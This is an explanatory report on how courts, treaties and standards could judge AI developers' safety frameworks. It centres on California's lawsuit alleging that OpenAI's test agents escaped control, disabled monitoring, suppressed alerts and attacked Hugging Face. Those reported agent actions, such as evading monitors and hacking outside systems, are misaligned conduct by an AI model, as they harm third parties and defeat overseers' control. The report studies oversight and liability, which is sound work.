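The first allegation is about compliance. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state says that OpenAI did not set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. A judge would decide this by comparing the framework's text with the monitoring OpenAI actually ran. Breaking an internal policy is not usually illegal in itself, but it can make OpenAI's public assurances misleading, and it can be evidence that OpenAI did not take reasonable precautions.

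The second allegation, that the safeguards were inadequate, could succeed even if the first failed. If OpenAI proved that the agents had escaped even though it ran every monitor its framework required, the state could still argue that the safeguards were too weak for models this capable. Conversely, if OpenAI had skipped some of the promised monitoring but kept the agents securely cut off from the internet, its safeguards might have been adequate although its statements about them were false.

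The deception claim is probably easier to win, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. A narrow ruling on those statements would do little to clarify how much safety the law requires. OpenAI could comply by describing its testing more modestly, much as KLM could have complied by changing its advertisements. But it could not stop making such statements entirely, because SB 53 requires it to publish a framework.

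### Whether the case relies on SB 53

The caption of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a nuisance. The state did not sue directly under SB 53, which is surprising at first because its allegation about monitoring is close to the kind of breach that SB 53 penalises.

The caption leaves open whether the state relies on SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law also bans "unlawful" practices, so the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. IBTimes UK describes the claim under that law as based on misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems. It does not mention SB 53, so it remains uncertain whether the state uses SB 53 in this way.

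The older laws on unfair competition and nuisance appeal to the state because they let a judge order a company to change its conduct. SB 53 allows higher penalties, but its enforcement clause provides no other remedy. The older laws also cover harms far smaller than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

Bonta may also be able to hold OpenAI to its promises without SB 53, by enforcing a separate agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, says that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

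### Remedies, response and status

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says this would mean monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

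The penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The state also says the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, and if each counted, the total would be $88 million. A court might instead count misleading statements, or the people who saw them. Unless the count is very high, the order to change OpenAI's conduct would matter more than the penalty.

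OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state still has to prove in court that OpenAI broke the law.

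### A company's own policy and industry custom as evidence

American courts generally let a claimant use a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. The rules show which dangers the company knew about and which precautions it thought practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision involving a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that the police department's driving rules could be evidence of how carefully the officer should have driven.

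Such rules are not conclusive. A company may promise more than the law requires, so a lapse such as the late tests at Birch, the invented developer with the stronger framework, is not automatically negligence. A court would ask whether the delay was unreasonable and whether it contributed to the harm. Alder also could not defend itself by proving that it had followed its weak framework exactly.

Courts treat industry custom similarly. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that would have sent a careful crew into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a receiver was cheap and would have prevented the loss. He wrote that an entire industry may be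 too slow to adopt new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

This weakens OpenAI's reply that every major lab faces the same problem. If other developers contain their agents better, their practice is evidence against OpenAI, and even if they don't, a court may find the whole industry's practice careless. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A judge who follows Hand would ask whether better methods were available at a reasonable cost.

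OpenAI has a better argument if effective precautions were not available. The tug owners could have bought a radio in a shop, but nobody sells a reliable way to supervise 1,200 agents that may be trying to evade it. The state could reply that isolating a test environment from the internet is a much older precaution, and that a company unable to contain a test should postpone it. Industry custom can also help a defendant, because a precaution that no competent developer has managed to adopt may be impractical.

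Written frameworks give courts more evidence of custom than they had in 1932. A claimant could use METR's comparison of frameworks to show that most companies had set conditions for halting deployment, and ask why the defendant had not. But a published commitment shows only what a company says it will do, so the claimant would also have to show that companies keep these commitments in practice. Those companies would need to have models comparable to the defendant's, because SaferAI found some of the most ambitious commitments at companies with less capable models.

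### Other cases against developers

In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against both deceptive and unfair practices, so it could use the inquiry to examine whether developers' safety claims are true or whether their safeguards are adequate.

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to children and other users while hiding its risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's case concerns what happened in OpenAI's testing programme, and the alleged victims include organisations that had not chosen to use its models. But Florida has since moved closer to California's concerns. In September, it asked the judge to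 bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen brought a much broader case in the same court. They want to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports the nonprofits' argument that the companies are violating California's public policy in favour of safe frontier AI and admit to risks they have no realistic plan to prevent. To grant the full order, a judge would in effect have to find that no leading developer's safeguards are adequate for its next model.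 As private parties, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' practices, which California does not have to do.

### Proving harm and causation

A negligence claim cannot succeed until someone has been hurt. If Alder's word filter is useless but nobody has yet used Alder's model to attack anything, no victim exists who could sue. The state can act earlier against misleading statements, and a court can order an end to a nuisance before it does more damage. But judges are usually more willing to intervene when harm has already occurred, and California can point to Hugging Face as an example.

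The claimant must also connect the harm to the missing safeguard. This should be easier in the Hugging Face case than in most others, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. Athrappully reports that California law bars developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defense. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, or that better monitoring would not have stopped it in time.

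Courts would find it much harder to connect a developer to a customer's misuse of its model. If a criminal made a pathogen with a model's help, the court would have to estimate how much the model added to what he already knew or could have found elsewhere, and whether a stricter safeguard would have stopped him or he would have used a rival's model instead. Shell made a similar argument that its customers could buy fuel from someone else. Frameworks are mainly meant to prevent disasters of this kind, where courts are least able to trace causation.

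### Secret evidence

The company holds much of the evidence about its safeguards. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information.

Now that there is a lawsuit, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce documents, and can question employees under oath. METR and Apollo Research have no power this strong under their agreements with developers. The judge can limit who sees trade secrets or dangerous technical details, so confidentiality is rarely a good reason to keep evidence from the court altogether. But the public may see little of that evidence, especially if the parties settle before trial.

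Litigation can also discourage candour. The state supports its case with OpenAI's own disclosures, such as the company's October report that agents inside it had been able to disable monitoring and suppress alerts. A company that expects its incident reports to appear in a complaint may write fewer of them. Evidence law offers some protection, because a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. That protection does not necessarily cover a report explaining what went wrong. Mandatory incident reporting would help more, because a company could not then avoid the risk by staying quiet.

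### Judges' expertise

A judge without technical training would have to decide whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough for hundreds of cooperating agents. Each side can hire experts, but the experts will probably disagree, and the judge may not be able to tell who is right.

California and federal courts can appoint neutral experts. In 1996, the federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review whether the implants caused disease throughout the body. They reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link. Their report helped courts with a question that juries had answered inconsistently. But AI changes a lot in two years, and neutral experts may be hard to find in such a small field.

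Judges can sometimes decide a case without settling the hardest technical question. As in a case against a surgeon, they can ask whether the defendant had a good reason for omitting a known precaution. For example, a judge could find that OpenAI should have disconnected a test environment without deciding what the ideal monitoring system would be. Deciding whether OpenAI's threshold for a Critical cyber risk should be lower would be much harder.

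### Judging after the event

California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has changed its safeguards since then. A trial could take years, and by then the company may no longer use the models involved. If a future failure killed thousands of people, a judgment could not undo it, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's warning, in a filing to the US financial regulator, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

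The prospect of being sued can still make a company more careful beforehand, and a court can act before trial by issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. To get one, a claimant usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order would. A developer would argue that stopping its research for months could cost it billions of dollars and erase its lead over rivals, so a judge would want strong evidence of danger.

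An injunction also has to specify what the company must do. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order did not specify how to comply. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely could have the same defect. An order to disconnect certain tests from the internet and keep monitoring records would be easier to enforce, but it could become obsolete if OpenAI's methods changed.

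A court can deal with this by appointing a monitor, an outsider who checks whether a company is obeying an order and reports to the judge. If the order required specific safeguards, the monitor would check compliance with the court's standard, which the company could not weaken by rewriting its framework. The judge could change the order as the technology changed, but would then have to supervise one company's research for years. The American court in the Juliana climate case refused to take on that kind of task.

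## What a treaty-style review body for AI could do

A California court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but it has little power over a developer in Beijing. An international body could in principle apply the same procedure to both developers. Several international bodies already collect information about AI safety, but none has the authority to declare a developer's safety framework inadequate.

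### What exists now

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them.

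The OECD published another 35 reports between 2 October and 19 November 2026. They include reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as from a Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. No Chinese organisation is on the list. The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what it receives, and taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. If Alder, the invented developer with the weak framework, described its word filter accurately, the OECD would publish its report next to one from its more careful rival, Birch.

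The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, has written a binding treaty on AI. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the European Union ratified it on 15 May. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, says the treaty takes effect three months after five parties, including three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date on which the treaty took effect for the EU, so the treaty does not appear to be in force yet.

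Once the treaty is in force, member governments will have to make sure someone assesses and reduces the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They will report to one another on how they do this. They could therefore discuss whether France supervises its developers properly, but they could not rule on a French company's safety framework.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits every year without prescribing policy. The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could report that word filters are easy to get around, but it has no mandate to grade a developer that relies on them.

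National AI institutes have more of the necessary expertise. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Since November 2024 an international network has helped the institutes compare their methods. But the institutes test models, and the British one has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The network does not include China, which had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers identified five Chinese organisations doing similar work.

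In the newest arrangement, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

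US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing a major breakthrough. The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

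Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the US or China would probably prompt an alert between the two governments. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on. Even then, if an American agent attacked a Chinese hospital, China could learn of the attack but would gain no right to question the safety framework that had failed to prevent it.

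### Proposals for a stronger body

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare begin with a limit on training compute, the number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but it is hard to hide. An agency could use chip sales, reports by cloud providers or satellite images of data centres to learn that a developer had crossed the limit, without waiting for the developer to declare it.

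The proposed limits vary by a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. The proposals also differ in how much they leave to a reviewer's judgement.

| Proposal | Who would review | What would trigger it | What would follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
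| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI institutes for models; accredited private auditors could check security and management | Compute above a limit the institutes set and revise | Governments make the developer pause if a model poses unacceptable risk |
| Trager and colleagues | An International AI Organisation that certifies countries | A country's need for a certificate showing that it meets international standards | Certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the uncertified country |
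| PauseAI | An international AI safety agency | 10^25 operations, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | The developer may not continue or release the model |
| Bilge | An International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission | 10^23 operations | Only a joint international laboratory may train larger models, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10^25 |

Bilge's treaty would largely remove the need to judge safety frameworks, because it sets a fixed limit on training compute instead. But fixed limits become outdated. The threshold in California's SB 53 is four times Bilge's absolute limit, so his treaty would prohibit the models that bring a developer under the Californian law. Most of the proposals provide for revising the limits, and Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so.

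Scholefield and colleagues' proposal comes closest to a full adequacy review. Its institutes would test models during development, with access to their inner workings, and would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in its setting. Auditors would check whether a developer's risk management was sufficient, not only whether it had followed its own rules. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

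This plan's weak point is enforcement. An American institute would often judge an American company's model, and the American government would have to order the pause. A government that feared losing its lead to China might find reasons to wait. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspections could reduce suspicion between states. Trager and colleagues would use trade, so that a country that was lenient with its developers would lose customers abroad. A study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues gives the trade approach some support. It found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

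Other researchers doubt that governments will agree to any of this soon and would rather strengthen the existing voluntary bodies. The talks between the United States and China support their doubts. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on.

### The Paris design for AI developers

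Governments that cannot agree on a strong agency might still accept something like the Paris Agreement. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws lessons from that treaty but does not work out how the treaty's procedures would apply to AI. Suppose governments copied those procedures closely, and each required the leading developers on its territory to take part.

Every developer would write its own safety framework, explain why it considered the framework adequate, and make each new version go further than the last. The biggest gain would come from companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published no framework by summer 2026. The public would learn which dangers they test for and what would make them stop. Anthropic would have had to argue in February 2026 that replacing its pledge to pause with new disclosures was a step forward, though nobody could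 have rejected that argument.

A common reporting form would then make the companies comparable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different baselines to measure how much a model helps would-be attackers, so their results are not directly comparable. The form could require every developer to run the same biology trial with the same baseline and to report how often it lost control of its agents during testing. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 such cases, but without figures from its rivals, nobody can tell whether it is unusually careless or counts them more carefully.

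The Hiroshima framework already provides a form, though a less demanding one. Nobody checks the answers, so expert review would add the most to what exists today. A review team could discover that Birch ran its biology tests late, or that another company's testers made so little effort that their reassuring result meant nothing. It could also compare public reports with private evidence, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. If governments also copied the Paris restrictions, the team could describe Alder's cyber threshold but could not say it is far too high.

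A periodic collective assessment would show what the frameworks achieve together. The UN panel could supply the evidence and the Global Dialogue could discuss it. The assessors would have to report the weakest protection on any highly capable model, rather than add up safeguards the way climate experts add up emissions, because someone whom eleven developers block can still turn to Alder. With so few developers, readers would soon guess which developer had the weakest protection, even if the rules allowed only collective findings. This could put some pressure on Alder, but it could also lead governments to fight over the wording.

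The last part of the review body would be a committee that contacts developers that have not published a framework or filed a report. It would reveal which developers these were and, if they answered, why they had not done so. For example, it could ask Mistral whether it lacked the staff to write the framework it had agreed in Seoul to write or had changed its mind, and offer help if it lacked staff. Some governments have ignored the equivalent climate committee, so developers would probably ignore this one too unless their own governments insisted on an answer.

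### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate reviewers must cover nearly two hundred states, but only twelve AI developers had published frameworks at the end of 2025. Assigning six reviewers to each developer, the number METR has at Anthropic, would take 72 people. The small number of developers makes a thorough adequacy review much easier to organise, but it also makes each absence more serious. Warming would barely change if one small country left the Paris Agreement, whereas a single developer outside an AI agreement could release the kind of model that the others had held back. This is why Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty would need both the United States and China.

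Governments can judge their own firms more easily than they can judge other states, because a company cannot veto a law that requires it to open its files, whereas the United Kingdom, for example, can refuse to let other states review its climate target. An international body would have less of this advantage, because it would have to work through governments that may want to protect their leading companies. Harvard International Review notes that many Americans think more regulation would give Chinese firms a "leg up". The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Economic rivalry also holds back climate policy, but governments do not regard emissions as a strategic asset.

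Judging whether safety frameworks are adequate is much harder because there is no agreed unit for measuring danger from AI. UNEP can add up states' climate pledges and calculate how far they fall short because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Compute is not a comparable unit for AI, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it, and test results are hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A reviewer could still object that Alder does no biology tests, but could not calculate how far the industry as a whole falls short.

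AI is simpler in one respect, though. Judging whether Britain's climate target is high enough requires deciding how to divide a global effort among countries. A reviewer could ask whether Birch's safeguards keep the risk from Birch's own models low without first deciding what Alder should do.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Analysts can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics even if its government misreports them. They can find a large data centre from its heat and electricity use, but they cannot see from outside whether the company's monitoring works. The evidence they need could also help a rival or an attacker. Mixed teams like those that review climate reports would be especially difficult, since Washington would not want Chinese officials examining the weights of an American model, and Beijing would have the same objection to American officials. One alternative in the literature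 is for each national institute to examine the models developed in its own country and for the others to accept its findings. This would protect secrets, but the United States and China would have to accept each other's findings despite their mutual distrust.

The Paris timetable would be far too slow. Developers can revise their frameworks every few months, as Anthropic did in 2026, so a year-long review could judge a text several versions old. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising compute limits as often as every couple of months. A conference of governments that decides by consensus could not do that, so it would have to delegate the work to technical staff. The fast pace does help reviewers in one way, because developers can act on criticism quickly. Alder could add biology tests to its framework within weeks, whereas a country may need a decade to replace its coal power stations.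 On balance, the pace still makes adequacy review harder, because reviewers have less time to reach a reliable judgement.

Climate harm is mostly cumulative. A country that narrowly misses its target causes slightly more warming and can make up for it with deeper cuts later, as the Kyoto Protocol's penalty assumed. A developer whose model helps someone release a deadly pathogen cannot make up for it in the next reporting period. Reviewers would therefore have to judge a framework before the developer relied on it, and someone would need the power to delay the model during the review.

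Sudden harm also gives reviewers less to learn from. They can use emissions data to check every year whether a climate policy is working, but several years without a disaster reveal little about whether safeguards could prevent a rare one. Smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are some of the best evidence available. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to make companies report harmful incidents, partly because people may support stronger measures only after seeing concrete harm. Governments could require these reports at home without waiting for a treaty, and the channel between Washington and Beijing will be of little use until they do.

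## Standards by which adequacy could be judged

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient. An outsider making that decision would need a standard, and reviewers who used different standards could reach opposite verdicts on the same framework. Some standards are easy to apply but only loosely connected to danger, while others measure danger directly but depend on estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence.

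### Peer practice and the state of the art

Under the standard of peer practice, a framework is adequate if its commitments are at least as strong as those of comparable developers. Graders, auditors and judges can all use this standard, because applying it takes little more than the published frameworks and some evidence that companies keep to them. For example, a framework with no conditions for halting development would be weaker in that respect than most of those METR compared.

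A reviewer who demands the state of the art compares a framework with the best methods available, even if few developers use them. This standard can be much higher than common practice. SaferAI's composite of the best published commitments scored 54%, while the median developer scored 18%.

German nuclear law is stricter. In a 1978 case about a reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that an operator must take whatever precautions the latest science shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build them, the authorities must refuse the licence. The difference would matter for AI because RAND considers it currently impossible to defend against the most capable state hackers. A developer with the best security in the industry would meet a state-of-the-art standard, but under the Kalkar rule it could not get a licence for a model that had to be safe from those hackers.

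Peer practice fails as a standard when developers weaken their safeguards together. In the 2025 version of its framework, as quoted by AiNews, OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Standards could still fall under those conditions. Suppose Alder, the invented developer with the weak framework, releases a powerful model with only a word filter. Its more careful rival, Birch, relaxes its safeguards to slightly above Alder's level, and three other developers follow Birch. All five now match their peers, at a level that four of them would have rejected a year earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study behind the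 54% figure, warns that developers who measure their risk against competitors could weaken standards in this way.

A fixed baseline would keep the standard from slipping. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But whoever chose the baseline would need some other standard to decide how high to set it.

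### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence law requires a developer to take the care that a reasonable developer would take in the same circumstances. Learned Hand, the judge who held the tug owners liable for having no radios, later expressed this standard as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone aboard if the burden of doing so (B) was smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

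B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost with the fall in expected loss. If P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, the developer owes the precaution when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Birch could add a safeguard that costs $200 million a year. Without it, Birch's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, an expected loss of $1 billion. With it, the chance falls to 0.2% and the expected loss to $200 million. The safeguard averts $800 million in expected loss, four times its cost, so Birch would be careless to leave it out.

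The cost is the easier side to measure. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion a year running them would pay $200 million a year for the monitoring, as much as Birch pays in the example.

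The probabilities are much less certain, and they can reverse the result. If the safeguard still removed four-fifths of the risk, but the original chance of disaster was 0.1% instead of 1%, it would avert only $80 million, and Birch could reasonably decline to pay for it. The safeguard breaks even at an original chance of 0.25%, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the real chance is above or below that.

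The result of a cost-benefit analysis also depends on the dollar value given to a life. In 1973, Ford engineers analysed a proposed American rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. They estimated that an $11 improvement to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. They valued preventing this harm at $49.5 million, using a government figure of about $200,000 per death. The improvement was not worth making on those numbers, but it would have been at $1 million per death.

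Judges usually apply this standard after someone has suffered harm, but a regulator could make the same comparison beforehand. The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a developer take reasonable care. If Birch could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, the $200 million safeguard would save it only $40 million a year in expected damages. Birch would lose money by adopting the safeguard, even though society would gain.

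### Due diligence scaled to risk and means

A duty of due diligence requires a developer to make an effort proportionate to the risk and to its own resources, but not to guarantee the result. The International Court of Justice applied a stringent version of this duty to climate change. A reviewer applying it to an AI developer would look at how hard the developer searched for dangers, how it responded to warnings, and how much staff time and computing power it gave to safeguards.

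This standard does not require estimating the probability of disaster, which is its main advantage over the Hand formula. California alleges that in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company missed signs that they had escaped. If that is true, a judge could find that a company with OpenAI's resources should have followed up on those signs, without calculating how likely the attack had been. But most of the evidence is in internal records, so a grader who reads only published documents could rarely apply this standard.

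The allowance for limited means is a problem when a small company has a dangerous model. A start-up with 30 employees might build a model as capable as Birch's by modifying one whose weights are public. If it had to make only the effort it could afford, the public would get less protection from an equally dangerous model. A better version of the standard would require more of richer companies but set a fixed minimum for all of them. A company that could not afford the minimum could not release the model.

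A developer might also take every known precaution and still have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. It would have met a standard based on effort, but the public could reasonably want it to stop.

### Progression without backsliding

Under a rule of progression, a reviewer compares a framework with its previous version. The new version may not weaken any commitment and must strengthen some. Anyone with both versions can check this, so it is the easiest standard to apply. It works best if developers state how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that readers can then see when a company raises that limit.

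It can be hard to tell whether a change makes a framework stricter or weaker. If Birch replaced testing every three months with testing before every release, the effect would depend on how often it released models. A framework can also become inadequate without any change to its wording, because the models it covers become more capable.

The bigger problem is that the standard ignores how strong a developer's framework was to begin with. Alder could lower its absurdly high cyber threshold slightly every year and pass each time, while Birch would fail for giving itself one more week between tests. A developer that expected such a rule would have a reason to start with a weak framework. A strict rule would also have held Anthropic to its old pledge to pause, whether or not the pledge was workable.

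American water law has a more flexible version. Since 1987, a factory that renews its permit under the Clean Water Act generally cannot get looser limits on what it discharges, but the law allows exceptions, such as when new information has emerged or the old permit contained a technical mistake. The permitting authority decides whether an exception applies. An AI regulator with the same power would have had to decide whether Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge were good enough, which would have been a limited form of adequacy review.

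### Numerical limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A numerical limit is the highest probability of a particular harm that an authority will accept over a given period. Aviation regulators worked theirs out from experience. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure, and divided the tenth equally among them:

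(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

A manufacturer therefore has to show that each such failure will happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. It must also ensure that no single fault, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. British safety regulators normally consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for any member of the public, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means it must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Aviation safety managers also use this test, which comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed.

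ALARP is stricter than the Hand formula. After Birch buys its $200 million safeguard, it still has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss, an expected loss of $200 million a year. Suppose a second safeguard would remove this risk for $600 million a year. Under the Hand formula, Birch could refuse, because the cost is three times the benefit. At an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British officials suggested that operators should accept costs of up to about ten times the benefit when the risk to the public is high. By that measure, Birch would have to buy the second safeguard.

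A numerical limit could make even a generous budget irrelevant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed that the risk from a single industrial activity should be considered intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of casualties to define catastrophic risk. Birch's remaining 0.2% is 1 in 500, ten times the British limit, and the disaster could be far larger. A developer could therefore take reasonable care by Hand's test and still run a risk that British officials would not tolerate from a chemical plant.

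A legislature or regulator would have to choose the limit, because how much risk to accept is a political decision. The EU's code of practice requires each developer to make the first proposal by writing its own risk acceptance criteria. Published frameworks offer little to build on, since all twelve developers in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

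A risk limit is unreliable when the people who want to proceed also estimate the risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of the engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would have grounded the fleet if NASA had used those engineers' estimate, but the managers' estimate was low enough for flights to continue.

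### Collective sufficiency

Under a standard of collective sufficiency, developers' frameworks would be adequate only if together they kept the total risk within a limit that society accepts, including the risk from developers that have no framework. A reviewer would divide that limit among developers, much as aviation regulators divided an acceptable total risk among a hundred possible failures.

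Suppose, again with invented numbers, that society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year from five developers together. Equal shares would allow each developer 1 in 50,000. In fact each runs a risk of 1 in 20,000. All five match their peers, so a reviewer who relied on peer practice would pass every one of them. But together they reach about 1 in 4,000:

5 × (1 in 20,000) = 1 in 4,000

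Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.5%, two and a half times the 0.2% that society accepts.

Adding up developers' risks works when each developer could cause its own accident, for instance by losing control of its agents. For misuse, the total risk depends mostly on the weakest safeguards.

Someone would also have to decide how to divide the limit among developers. If a sixth developer entered the market, an equal share would fall to 1 in 60,000, and the other five would have to tighten their safeguards. A developer whose models are far behind the leaders' might not need its full share.

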